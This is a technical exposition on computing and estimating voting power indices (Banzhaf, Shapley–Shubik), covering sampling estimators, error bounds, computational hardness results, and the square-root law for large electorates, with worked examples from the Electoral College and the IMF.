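| State's electoral votes | β | Samples, testing for swings | Queries, testing for swings | Samples or queries, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.466 | 114 | 3,300 | 360 |
| 15 | 0.115 | 770 | 22,000 | 7,500 |
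| 3 | 0.023 | 4,300 | 122,000 | 191,000 |

When only queries are available, the difference of averages is more accurate than testing for swings for voters whose index exceeds roughly 2/n. In the Electoral College, the threshold is about 0.036, so testing for swings would be better only for the 14 members with three or four votes.

The variance of 1/k applies to rules that pass about half of all motions. If a voter has a veto, p₀ is 0 and the variance is 2β(1 − β)/k. The United States has a veto in the IMF at the 85% quota, so the difference of averages would need only twice as many samples as testing for swings, even though the US index is tiny.

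Wang and Jia also prove that a number of queries proportional to ln(n/δ)/ε² is enough for their estimator to keep the errors of all voters below ε with failure probability δ. Their bound for drawing separate coalitions for each voter is n times as large. That comparison overstates the new estimator's advantage, because separate sampling takes 2n queries to give each voter one sample, and shared testing of a voting rule takes about a quarter as many. They also show that every estimator needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries, which leaves a wide gap between the best known method and the proven limit.

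### Free swing tests without a vote total

Some rules have no weights but enough structure that swing tests take almost no computation. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new item by a vote among the few training examples most similar to it. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to correct labels. An example is decisive if adding it to a random subset of the others changes whether the classifier labels a test item correctly.

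If five neighbors vote, the program needs to keep only the six members of the sampled subset that are closest to the test item. To test an example outside the subset, it checks whether the example is close enough to replace the fifth neighbor and whether that would change the majority. To test one of the five voting members, it replaces that member with the sixth neighbor. Testing all n examples on one sample then takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n, compared with n² when each example has its own subset.

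Zhang and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values, which they computed with a version of the table of vote totals. They measured error as the largest deviation for any example, divided by the largest exact value. On 10,000 examples with weighted votes, sampling was 25 times as fast as the exact method at a deviation of about 0.02. The advantage shrank at smaller deviations, which required more samples. With unweighted votes, the exact method was fast enough that sampling offered no such gain, even for 100,000 examples. The paper leaves the error bound for sampling to standard techniques. Hoeffding's inequality gives one, because each sample contributes only 1, 0 or −1.

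They also tried drawing random orderings of the examples and reweighting the results to match the Banzhaf index, but this was slower and less stable. In a random ordering of 10,000 examples, an example is equally likely to have any number of others before it. Under the coin-flip assumption, 95% of coalitions have between about 4,900 and 5,100 members, so roughly 2% of the positions get nearly all the weight.

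### Correcting estimates that are in the wrong order

In a weighted game, a heavier voter's true index is never lower than a lighter voter's, but random estimates can reverse this order. Matsui and Matsui correct this with isotonic regression, which finds the correctly ordered values closest to the estimates. The program lists the voters from heaviest to lightest. Wherever a voter has more sampled swings than the one before, the program replaces both counts with their average. It repeats this, merging neighboring groups where necessary, until no count is higher than the one before it.

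In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3 and 2, the true indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose 20 samples contain 16 swings for the first voter, 4 for the second and 7 for the third.

| Weight | Swings in 20 samples | Raw estimate | Corrected swings | Corrected estimate | True β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.35 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

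The correction reduces the total squared error from 0.015 to about 0.004. Matsui and Matsui prove that the corrected values are the ordered indices under which the observed counts are most probable. Their formula assumes that the counts of different voters are independent, which is false when the voters share samples. Even then, the correction cannot increase the total squared error if the true values are in the assumed order, because it moves the estimates to the nearest set of values in that order.

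The correction causes a slight bias. When two voters with different weights have equal power, the heavier one's estimate is too high on average and the lighter one's is too low. The gain also disappears as the sample grows. With 1,000 samples of the Electoral College, the estimates of states one electoral vote apart are often in the wrong order. With the 38,100 samples that guarantee an absolute error of at most 0.01 for every state, they are almost never in the wrong order, so the correction has almost no effect.

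### Mann and Shapley's rotations

Attempts to get more accuracy from each sample are almost as old as the computation of power indices. In the 1960 RAND memorandum *Values of Large Games, IV*, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling to estimate the power of the states in the Electoral College. They were estimating the Shapley–Shubik index, so they sampled orderings of the voters rather than coalitions.

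Matsui and Matsui's most effective technique is the cycling scheme. The program sets one state aside and shuffles the other 50. It then repeatedly moves the first state in line to the end until it has used all 50 rotations. In each rotation, it inserts the state it set aside at each of the 51 possible positions. One shuffle thus yields 2,550 orderings, in which each of the other states occupies every place equally often. This removes much of the noise that comes from a large state happening to be near the front or back.

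In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, voter D is pivotal when the voters before D have exactly five votes. If the shuffle gives A, B, C, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. Placing D in each of the four possible positions in each rotation gives 12 orderings. D is pivotal only in BCDA, so the estimate is 1/12, which is D's exact Shapley–Shubik index. The other possible cycle gives the same estimate. An ordinary sample of one ordering would have given 0 or 1. In larger games the rotation scheme isn't exact, but it is still unbiased.

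Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, then computed the indices exactly, and the results agreed with their earlier finding of a systematic bias in favor of the larger states. Banzhaf later credited them with one of the two calculations behind his figures for the Electoral College. *Banzhaf Power Index* treats that calculation as another sampling study, but by then Mann and Shapley also had the exact method.

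The cycling scheme has no direct counterpart for the Banzhaf index, which ignores order. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, so that every voter votes yes exactly once in the pair, adds no information when testing for swings under a bare-majority rule with an odd total number of votes. A voter is decisive in a coalition exactly when they are decisive in its complement, so the second sample repeats the first.

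### Fitting a substitute for the rule

The noise in the difference of averages comes from the size of the results, not from the changes a voter causes. Suppose the program averages 2 for every winning coalition that includes voter i, −2 for every winning coalition that excludes i, and 0 for every losing coalition. This estimate is unbiased but has a variance of about 2/k for a rule that passes half of all motions. Scoring wins as 1/2 and losses as −1/2, then multiplying by 2 or −2 as before, halves the variance to about 1/k. Subtracting the constant 1/2 doesn't change the index, because it lowers the expected score with voter i and without voter i equally.

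*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) extends this idea by replacing the constant with a substitute model, a simple function f that approximates the rule and whose indices are easy to compute exactly.

1. Draw coalitions at random, query each one, and divide them into ten parts.
2. For each part, fit a substitute f to the results in the other nine.
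3. Compute the Banzhaf indices of f exactly.
4. Use the part left out to estimate the indices of the remainder, which is the true result minus the value of f, and add them to the indices of f.
5. Average the ten sets of estimates.

If f is linear, adding voter i to any coalition raises f by the same amount, which is voter i's index. Witter and colleagues also use collections of decision trees, which can represent more complicated rules, and give an efficient way to compute the trees' indices. Leaving out one part of the sample for each fit keeps the estimates unbiased, because no coalition is used both to fit a substitute and to correct it.

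The best linear substitute has the Banzhaf indices as its coefficients, and the corrected estimate has a variance of (1 − the sum of all voters' β²)/k. In the Electoral College, the squares of the 51 indices add up to 0.65, so the variance falls from about 1/k to 0.35/k. This would beat testing for swings even for the smallest states if the program could only query coalitions. But the weights are known, so testing for swings has a variance of 0.022/k for a state with three votes, and a substitute is pointless.

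Witter and colleagues measured much larger gains in machine learning, where a coalition is a subset of a model's input features and its value is the model's prediction. On datasets with at least 30 features and a budget of 40 queries per feature, the mean squared error for the Banzhaf index, relative to the squared size of the true values, was 0.00006 with a tree-based substitute and 0.00015 with a linear one, compared with 0.051 for the best earlier method they listed. The typical relative error was therefore about 0.8% with trees and 23% with the earlier method. But the models they explained were themselves collections of decision trees, which a tree-based substitute is well suited to imitate. A voting rule with a sharp quota may be harder to fit.

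Their method also has a proven error bound. For the Banzhaf index, if it uses g²n/(εδ) independent samples, where g is the number of parts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared errors of all n voters add up to at most 4ε times the mean squared remainder of the worst substitute. The bound is loose. With ten parts, 51 voters, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it requires 10.2 million samples, and the expected total of the squared errors is then about 2,000 times smaller than the bound. It also doesn't give a margin of error in advance, because the size of the remainder depends on how well the substitutes fit.

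*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to interactions, which measure the joint effect of two or more players beyond their separate effects. Across 54 datasets, its tree-based method had lower errors than the best earlier estimators with both few and many queries. The researchers found that step 4 reliably improves estimates for single players but can make interaction estimates worse, because the variance of the correction grows with the number of players and the size of the group. They recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

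Without the correction, the estimates are exact for the substitute but can remain wrong for the real game, no matter how many coalitions the program samples. Thies and colleagues prove bounds on the correction's variance, but these don't strictly apply to their own procedure because it uses the same coalitions to fit the substitute and to correct it.

### Predicting the index without sampling

A substitute model must be refitted for every new game. In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) instead trained graph neural networks on many games, so that the models could predict the indices of a new game without any coalition queries. In these games, each player controls some of the lines in a network, and a coalition's value is the largest flow its lines can carry from a source to a target. A graph neural network takes such a network as input and combines information from neighboring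 points.

The data consisted of 200,000 random networks for each combination of settings, with 20 to 100 points and 5, 10 or 20 players. The models were trained on 80% of the networks and tested on the rest. The target values were computed exactly for 5 and 10 players. For 20 players, they were estimated from 10,000 sampled coalitions, so the models were trained and tested on figures that contained sampling error.

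The best model took 0.6 to 0.7 milliseconds per network, compared with 0.19 to 20 seconds for sampling, which made it 300 to 32,000 times faster. Training took 2 to 12 hours, and computing the answers to train on can take much longer. At 20 seconds each, sampling the answers for 200,000 of the slowest networks would take 46 days on one processor. The method saves time only for someone who needs the indices of a very large number of similar games.

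Accuracy also depended on how closely the new games resembled the training data. Models trained on games with 20 players worked well on games with 5 or 10, but those trained on 5-player games performed much worse on larger ones. Models trained only on networks in which every point was connected to every other did poorly on sparser networks.

Kempinski and Kachman report measured errors but prove no error bound. With random sampling, a user can calculate a margin of error for the game at hand. A neural network's prediction comes with no such margin, and checking it for a new game requires sampling that game or computing its indices exactly.

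## What random sampling cannot guarantee

A user can calculate random sampling's margin of error for any voting rule, but the margin limits only the absolute error. When a voter's index is very small, an estimate can be within the margin and still not show whether the voter has any power at all.

### Zero swings in k samples

If voter i's true index is β, the chance that k samples contain no swing for i is (1 − β)^k, or about e^(−kβ) when β is small. This chance falls to 5% when kβ reaches ln 20, which is about 3. Finding no swings in k samples therefore gives an upper limit of 3/k for β at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

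With n = 18,445 samples, the limit 3/n is 0.00016, about 60 times tighter than the 0.01 from Hoeffding's inequality. For the limit to hold for all 51 members of the Electoral College at once, the 3 must be replaced by ln(51/0.05), or about 6.9.

The smallest index above zero is 1/2^(n−1), for a voter with a single swing. If no sampled coalition is a swing, bringing the 95% upper confidence limit below that value takes about 3 × 2^(n−1) samples, three times the number of coalitions the other voters can form. In the 1958 Council, Luxembourg's partners could form 32 coalitions, so ruling out an index of 1/32 at 95% confidence takes 95 random samples. Listing all 32 coalitions is quicker and gives a certain answer.

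A single swing, by contrast, proves that a voter has power, because anyone can check it by adding up the votes.

Finding no swings in a large sample doesn't show that a voter is weak compared with the others. The United States has a veto in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at the 85% quota, but it takes about 130,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one of its swings. In a 50-member body that decides unanimously, every member has a veto and an index of 1/2^49, so any sample of realistic size would give all of them an estimate of 0, the same as for a voter with no power.

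### A relative error for every voter

The rule of Dagum and colleagues, which samples until it finds a fixed number of swings, meets its relative-error guarantee for every voter with some power, but it can take a very long time. For example, in a game built from 40 long numbers that have only one even split, the voter X of weight 1 has two swings among 2^40 coalitions. Collecting 1,167 swings therefore takes about 6 × 10^14 samples, almost 600 times the number of coalitions.

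Any method that guarantees a relative error below 100% for every voter in every weighted game must return 0 for a voter without power and a positive estimate for everyone else. It would therefore solve the NP-hard problem of detecting powerless voters. This is true even if the permitted error is 99%, or if the estimate only has to be within a factor of a million of the truth.

Randomness doesn't remove the difficulty. Even a randomised method that meets its guarantee only two times out of three could be used to decide whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, because repeating it and taking the majority answer makes mistakes as rare as one likes. A program can also use the method to find a split. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, each group must add up to 5. The program puts the 3 in the first group and checks whether some of the remaining numbers add up to 2, which is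 the same as checking whether a voter of weight 1 has power when the remaining numbers are the other voters' weights and the quota is 3. Some do, so it adds a 1 and checks whether the rest can supply 1 more. They can, and adding the second 1 completes the group. The program checks the sums before reporting a split, so it never reports one that doesn't exist.

The class RP (randomised polynomial time) contains the problems that a fast random method can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, while finding a true yes at least half the time. If such a method could bound the relative error for every voter, all of NP would be inside RP, which most researchers believe is false. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2013), in *Deterministic Approximate Counting for Juntas of Degree-2 Polynomial Threshold Functions*, apply the same principle to the probability that a quadratic expression in n coin tosses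 is at least 0, and conclude that only an absolute error is achievable. For any fixed absolute error, they give a polynomial-time method that uses no random numbers.

In *On the computational complexity of weighted voting games* (2009), Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues state the corresponding limit for the Shapley–Shubik index, which is also zero exactly when the voter has no swing. They prove a similar result for the nucleolus, a way of dividing a payoff that makes the worst-treated coalitions as well off as possible. Their proof also uses a voter of weight 1 and a quota just above half of the other votes.

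### Why fast counting of winning coalitions doesn't help

This impossibility seems to clash with a positive result about the knapsack problem, which involves packing items into a bag with a weight limit. Computing the exact number of sets that fit is #P-hard, but *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda, 2010) gives an algorithm that approximates it to any relative error ε in about n³/ε steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A coalition wins when the voters outside it have at most C − q votes, where C is the total weight. The number of winning coalitions is therefore a knapsack count, which this algorithm approximates quickly even if the weights have thirty digits.

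The usual table has a column for every vote total. Stefankovic and colleagues instead assign each column a number of solutions, rounded to a power of 1 + ε/(n + 1), and store in it the smallest weight limit that allows that many. With 50 items and ε = 0.1, this takes about 17,700 columns, regardless of how large the weights are.

An older method by Martin Dyer, which *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains, can use random sampling to give a relative error here.

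1. Scale the weights down so that the limit becomes n², and round them down to whole numbers.
2. Count the solutions of this easier problem exactly with a table.
3. Draw random solutions from the table and check what fraction of them also meets the original limit.

Rounding down admits some sets that are too heavy, but at least one in n + 1 of the admitted sets is a genuine solution. That fraction is large enough to estimate with 3(n + 1) ln(2/δ)/ε² samples, or about 56,400 for 50 items, a 10% error and 95% confidence.

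*Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (December 2026) gives a much faster counting algorithm. Its running time is roughly proportional to n + 1/ε, even if only a tiny fraction of all sets fits within the limit. The algorithm draws heavy items less often than light ones, so that a random set has a 40% to 60% chance of fitting, and corrects for this bias in the calculation.

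None of this contradicts the impossibility result, because a knapsack count is never zero: the empty set always fits. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions whose totals lie in a window, and the window may be empty. A voter's number of swings is the difference between two knapsack counts:

swings = A − B,

where A is the number of coalitions of the others that win with voter i and B is the number that win without voter i. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* also computes swings by subtracting one running total from another, but there both totals are exact. If each count has a relative error of up to ε, the difference can be wrong by ε(A + B). Its relative error is then up to ε(A + B)/(A − B), which is enormous when A and B are nearly equal.

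The table shows what happens when both counts are within 1% of the truth.

| Voter | A | B | A − B | Largest possible error in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, with the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 37 of 64 | 27 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 6.4% |
| State with three electoral votes | 50.8% | 48.5% | 2.3% | 43% |
| X, with 40 long numbers and one even split | 2^39 + 1 | 2^39 − 1 | 2 | 5.5 billion times the index |
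| United States, IMF at the 85% quota | 0.0023% | 0 | 0.0023% | 1% |

For the small state, counting to within 0.02% would reduce the error in the index to about 1%. For X with the 40 numbers, the counts would have to be accurate to about one part in a trillion, and all these methods take at least on the order of 1/ε steps to count to within a relative error of ε. Each number added to the list halves the allowed error, so the time again grows exponentially.

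The approximation does work in the last row. No coalition can win without a voter who has a veto, so B is 0 and there is nothing to subtract. More generally, a voter's number of swings equals the number of winning coalitions times the fraction of them that would lose without that voter. This fraction is Coleman's "power to prevent action". A program can estimate it by using Dyer's method to draw random winning coalitions, instead of sampling from all coalitions.

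In the IMF at the 85% quota, for example, Kurz's 2016 figures imply that Tuvalu is decisive in about 1.6% of winning coalitions. Estimating its index to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 24,000 random winning coalitions, compared with about a billion coalitions drawn by coin toss. Sampling winning coalitions fails for voters like X with the 40 numbers, who are decisive in almost none of them.

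### Hidden coalitions

A second limit applies when a program can learn about a voting rule only by asking whether given coalitions win, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. The earlier limit on deterministic methods relied on an opponent who could predict every query. Such an opponent can't predict random queries, but Bachrach and colleagues prove that randomised methods can't reach every accuracy either. In their proof, the decisive coalitions are hidden so well that random queries also miss them.

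As in the earlier proof, voter Z can change the outcome only when exactly half of the n other voters vote yes, and those yes voters always lose without Z. A coin toss then determines which of two kinds of voting rule applies.

- With heads, exactly half of the others also lose with Z, so Z's index is 0.
- With tails, 2^n/Q of these middle coalitions, chosen at random, win with Z. Z's index is then exactly 1/Q.

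The only useful query is a middle coalition together with Z. For large n, each such query has a chance of about 1.25√n/Q of hitting a hidden coalition. With 100 other voters and Q = 10^12, there are more than 10^18 hidden coalitions among about 10^29 middle ones, so a billion queries would have only a 1.3% chance of finding one. If every query returns "loses", the method cannot tell the two kinds of rule apart, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 1/(2Q) under one of them.

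Every deterministic method therefore fails nearly half the time on rules drawn in this way. A randomised method amounts to choosing a deterministic method at random, so it also fails nearly half the time on average over these rules. It must then fail that often on at least one of them. Computer scientists call this step Yao's minimax principle.

If Q grows faster than every fixed power of n, no polynomial number of queries is enough for an error of 1/Q. Sampling reaches an error of 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n with polynomially many samples, so Bachrach and colleagues regard it as close to the best possible. However, their proof rules out only methods that need far fewer than about Q/√n queries for an error of 1/Q, whereas Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size proportional to Q². Wang and Jia's lower bound uses the same principle and leaves a similar gap.

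The theorem also describes how the required number of queries grows with the number of voters, n, rather than how many are needed for a particular electorate. One of its examples is an error of 1/2^√n, which eventually requires exponentially many queries. For 100 voters, however, that error is about 0.001, and 1.9 million samples achieve it at 95% confidence.

Like the deterministic limit, this one doesn't apply when the weights are known, because a program can use them directly instead of searching for swings one coalition at a time. With 100 voters, weights of at most 100 and a simple majority, the table of vote totals gives every exact index in about half a million steps, including indices of 10^−12 or 0. If the weights have many digits, the query limit still doesn't apply, but telling a zero index from a non-zero one is NP-hard.

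### Rankings from overlapping intervals

A program that sorts voters by their estimates always produces a ranking, even when the sample doesn't support one. In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, voters B and C have equal power. If the program uses the same 1,000 samples for both, they have only about a 2% chance of getting equal numbers of swings, so the program nearly always ranks one above the other. With 100,000 samples, the chance of a tie drops to 0.2%, so a false ranking is more likely even though the two estimates are usually closer together.

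Sorting the estimates also exaggerates differences. The eight Electoral College members with three votes all had an index of 0.023. With 1,000 separate samples for each, the highest of the eight estimates would be about 0.030 on average and the lowest about 0.016, so the first would appear to have almost twice the power of the last.

Wang and Jia note that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, two voters whose true values differ by at least 2ε stay in the right order. But someone who needs estimates doesn't know the true values and can compare only the intervals. A published table should therefore group voters whose intervals overlap.

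In a weighted game, a heavier voter never has less power than a lighter one. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2022) describe a sampling method for the Shapley–Shubik index whose estimates always respect this order. Neither that method nor isotonic regression shows whether the heavier voter has strictly more power. *Monte Carlo Methods* (2021) notes that checking whether two given voters differ in power is NP-complete.

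Sampling can need an impractical number of draws to distinguish two voters' power. In Matsui and Matsui's construction, when 40 long numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums in only one way, the indices of the two large voters, P and R, differ by only 2/2^40. Detecting that difference above the noise takes about 6 × 10^23 samples, even when both estimates use the same samples. The exact method of two sorted halves needs lists of only about two million entries.

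### Errors in normalised shares

A normalised share depends on the indices of all the voters, so an error in any of them affects it. If each of n estimates can be off by ε, their sum can be off by nε. For the Electoral College, with n = 51 and ε = 0.01, the sum can be off by 0.51 on a total of 4.19, or 12%.

The lower end of a safe interval for a voter's share combines the lowest value of that voter's index with the highest values for everyone else, and the upper end does the reverse. The largest state in the 1990s apportionment had β = 0.466 and a share of 11.1%. With ε = 0.01 for all members, its index lies between 0.456 and 0.476, but its share can be anywhere from 9.8% to 12.9%. The state held 10.0% of the votes, so this interval does not show whether its share of power exceeded its share of votes. Settling that question takes more than 60,000 shared samples, instead of 38,100.

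These are worst cases. In practice, many of the errors cancel, but this doesn't help every voter. The estimated total depends heavily on how many very close votes the sample contains, because about 25 members are decisive at once in the closest votes. By a rough calculation, 18,445 shared samples give a typical relative error of 0.8% in the largest state's index, but about 1.4% in its share of the total. For a state with three votes, whose swings all come from very close votes, dividing by the total reduces the error slightly, from 4.8% to about 4.4%.

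Shares become almost meaningless when swings are rare. In the IMF at the 85% quota, 18,445 shared samples contain on average about 13 swings for all 188 members combined. About half of that average comes from winning coalitions, which have on average 31 decisive members each, but there is an 81% chance that the sample includes no winning coalition. The normalised shares would still add up to 100% unless the sample contained no swings, in which case the program would divide zero by zero.

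## One voter among millions: the formula, and what sampling would cost

For any one voter in a referendum with 100 million voters, the number of coalitions the others can form has about 30 million digits. The Banzhaf index is still easy to calculate if everyone has one vote and a simple majority decides, because only the number of yes votes matters.

### An even split among the others

Suppose the number of voters n is odd, so that a tie is impossible. As in the earlier example with 101 voters, a voter decides the result when exactly half of the other n − 1 people vote yes. With C(a, b) again standing for the number of ways to choose b people from a,

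β = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n−1).

With five voters, six of the 16 coalitions of the other four contain exactly two people, so β is 6/16, or 3/8.

For large n, Stirling's formula, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, simplifies this expression. Let the number of other voters be 2j.

1. C(2j, j) equals (2j)! divided by j! × j!.
2. Stirling's formula turns (2j)! into √(4πj) × (2j/e)^(2j), and j! × j! into 2πj × (j/e)^(2j).
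3. Dividing the first by the second cancels the powers of j and e, leaving 2^(2j) × √(4πj)/(2πj).
4. The factor 2^(2j) cancels with the divisor 2^(n−1), because n − 1 = 2j. The rest simplifies to 1/√(πj).

Since j is almost exactly n/2,

β ≈ √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives this derivation and calls the result the Penrose square root law. Quadrupling the number of voters halves each voter's index. For 100 million voters, β is about 0.00008, so a voter is decisive in about one vote out of 12,500.

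The bell curve leads to the same formula. When n people toss coins, the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of √n/2. The chance of hitting the exact middle is the height of the curve at its peak, 1/(√(2π) × √n/2) = √(2/(πn)). For 100 million voters, the standard deviation is only 5,000 votes, so 95% of referendums would end with the yes side within 10,000 votes of half. Real elections are rarely that close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found that the chance of a decisive vote in real elections is roughly proportional to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

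If n is even, a tie is possible and defeats the motion, so a voter is decisive when the others cast one more yes than no. With four voters, this happens in three of eight cases, so β is again 3/8. In general, each voter in a body with an even number of members has the same index as a voter in a body with one more member. Kurth (2008) also works through the even case in *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*.

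The formula's relative error is about 1/(4n), which follows from a more precise expansion in *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (Yu, 2026). The formula's value is slightly too low for odd n and slightly too high for even n.

| Voters | Exact β | √(2/(πn)) | Relative error | Decisive in one vote out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.357 | 5% | 2.7 |
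| 101 | 0.07959 | 0.07939 | 0.25% | 12.6 |
| 10,001 | 0.0079786 | 0.0079784 | 0.0025% | 125 |
| 100,000,001 | 0.00007979 | 0.00007979 | 0.00000025% | 12,533 |

A program can also compute the exact expression by multiplying the fractions 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 and so on up to (n − 2)/(n − 1). For 100 million voters, that means multiplying 50 million fractions, which takes about a second. The number of steps grows in proportion to n.

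Another common method, subtracting the logarithms of factorials, is less accurate than the simple formula at this size. The logarithm of 100,000,000! is about 1.7 billion, so ordinary 16-digit arithmetic keeps only six or seven decimal places of it. The result has a relative error of about one in ten million, 40 times that of the formula.

### How many voters there are

For a national electorate, uncertainty about n matters far more than the approximation error. β is proportional to 1/√n, so a roll that lists 2% too many people makes β about 1% too low, whereas the formula's own error is equivalent to miscounting the electorate by half a person.

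Rolls can be wrong by much more than 2%. Deccan Chronicle's *Voter Count Falls 12.2% After SIR In Five Poll-Bound States* (2026) reports that India's election authorities recently revised the rolls of five states, and the number of registered voters fell from 187.1 million to 164.3 million. In Uttar Pradesh, the largest of the five, the number fell from 154.4 million to 125.6 million in the draft roll, then rose to 134.0 million in the final one. In a statewide vote on a single question, each voter's index would be one in 15,600 on the old roll and one in 14,500 on the final one. The index differs by 7%, although the revision may have changed little about who actually votes.

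The electorate can be counted as registered voters or as people who voted. The United States had 211,144,275 active registered voters in November 2024, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). The commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) puts the number who voted at 158 million, nearly 65% of citizens of voting age. The table shows what each number would mean for a national referendum decided by simple majority.

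| Who counts as a voter | n | Decisive in one vote out of |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of voting age | about 244 million | 19,600 |
| Active registered voters | 211 million | 18,200 |
| People who voted in 2024 | 158 million | 15,800 |

The last row applies to someone who is certain to vote and expects 158 million ballots in total. The first two rows apply if everyone eligible or everyone registered votes.

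Kurth includes abstention in the index. Each of the other N voters chooses yes, no or abstention with equal probability, and the motion passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. If K of them vote, there are C(N, K) possible groups of voters, and in each group C(K, K/2) voting patterns make the remaining voter decisive, with K/2 rounded down if K is odd. The index is the sum of C(N, K) × C(K, K/2) for every K from 0 to N, divided by 3^N. For three voters, it is (1 + 2 + 2)/9 = 5/9, compared with 1/2 when nobody can abstain.

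For large electorates, Kurth's result is approximately √(3/(πn)), and he found the error negligible for populations between 100,000 and 100 million. The approximation is the original formula with n replaced by 2n/3, the expected number of votes cast. More generally, if each voter takes part with probability t, the index is about √(2/(πtn)). With 100 million people on the roll and two thirds of them voting, a voter is decisive in about one vote in 10,200.

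These formulas apply only if abstentions don't affect the result. Some rules require yes votes from a fixed share of everyone on the roll, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

### Estimating the same index by sampling

Taking 18,445 samples guarantees an absolute error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, but that guarantee is useless here because the error margin is 125 times the size of the index. The expected number of swings in the sample is 1.5, and there is a 23% chance of finding none. With one swing, the estimate is 32% too low, and with two it is 36% too high, so no possible result comes within 30% of the true value.

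Estimating the index to within 10% takes about 4.8 million samples according to the formula for relative error, while Hoeffding's formula gives 29 billion. Sampling takes more computation as the electorate grows because swings become rarer and each sample requires more coin tosses.

| Voters | Samples for a 10% error | Coin tosses | Samples by Hoeffding's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 47,800 | 4.8 × 10^8 | 2.9 million |
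| 1,000,001 | 481,000 | 4.8 × 10^11 | 290 million |
| 100,000,001 | 4.8 million | 4.8 × 10^14 | 29 billion |

An electorate 100 times as large requires ten times as many samples and 1,000 times as many coin tosses. At a billion tosses per second, the 4.8 million samples for 100 million voters take five and a half days, and the 29 billion samples take 92 years. Processors can handle 64 tosses in one step, which reduces these times to about two hours and 17 months.

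A faster program would draw the total number of yes votes from its known probability distribution instead of tossing a coin for each voter. The 4.8 million samples would then take about a second, but they would be unnecessary, because that distribution already includes the probability of an even split, which is the index.

### Pooling 100 million identical voters

Since all the voters have the same index, one could use each sample for every voter and average the 100 million estimates. This only halves the number of samples needed, because the estimates are not independent. If they were, the number would fall by a factor of 100 million.

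When one voter is decisive, about half the electorate is too. Suppose there are 2j + 1 voters and the program tosses a coin for each of them. If j + 1 vote yes, the motion passes by one vote, and every yes voter is decisive. If j vote yes, it fails by one vote, and every no voter is decisive. In all other cases, no voter is decisive. With about 100 million voters, a sample therefore contains either about 50 million swings or none.

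These near ties occur with probability about 2β, or once in 6,300 samples, and half the voters are decisive in each. Averaging over all voters therefore amounts to counting near ties, which are only twice as common as swings for a single voter. With k samples, the variance is about β/(2k), compared with β/k for one voter, so estimating β to within 10% still takes 2.4 million samples.

The voters' estimates are more useful when they don't depend on swings. A voter's chance of being on the winning side minus the chance of being on the losing side equals β, which is a restatement of Penrose's original definition. Adding this up over all voters shows that the expected number of winners minus the expected number of losers equals the sum of the indices. Under simple majority with equal votes, the winners outnumber the losers by the margin of victory, so

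β = (average margin of victory) / n.

For five voters, the margin is 5 in two of the 32 possible votes, 3 in ten and 1 in the other 20. The average margin is 60/32 = 1.875, and dividing by five gives 0.375, as before.

With 100 million voters, the average margin is about 7,980 votes. Near ties are rare, but every simulated referendum gives a margin to average, and the margin's standard deviation is only about three quarters of its mean. About 220 samples are enough to estimate β from the average margin to within 10% at 95% confidence, no matter how large the electorate is. For 100 million voters, this takes 22 billion coin tosses, or 22 seconds at a billion tosses per second.

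This is the difference-of-averages estimator from machine learning, applied to all the voters at once. With this estimator, measuring one voter's power in this electorate would take about 60 billion samples. But its errors are almost uncorrelated between voters, unlike those of swing tests, so averaging over the voters cancels most of them. The shortcut requires votes to be fair coin flips and voters to have identical roles.

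### How much power a rule can give to many voters

In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) determines whether a different voting rule would give people more power, provided the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra yes vote never turns a passing motion into a failing one. Almost all real voting rules are monotone. Without this condition, there is no useful limit on voters' power. If a motion passed whenever the number of yes votes was odd, every voter would always be decisive and have an index of 1.

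For any monotone rule, the indices add up to the expected number of winners minus the expected number of losers. In any one vote, that difference is largest when the larger camp wins. The larger camp always wins under simple majority, so with an odd number of voters no monotone rule has a higher total. The average index under any monotone rule is therefore at most about √(2/(πn)), which is just under 0.00008 for 100 million voters.

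A few people can still have much more power than the rest, but the squares of all the indices add up to at most 1. To prove this, let x_i be +1 if voter i votes yes and −1 if they vote no, and let R be +1 if the motion passes and −1 if it fails.

1. The average of x_i × R over all possible votes is β_i, because the product is +1 when the voter is on the winning side and −1 otherwise.
2. Let S be the sum of β_i × x_i over all voters. By step 1, the average of S × R is the sum of the squared indices.
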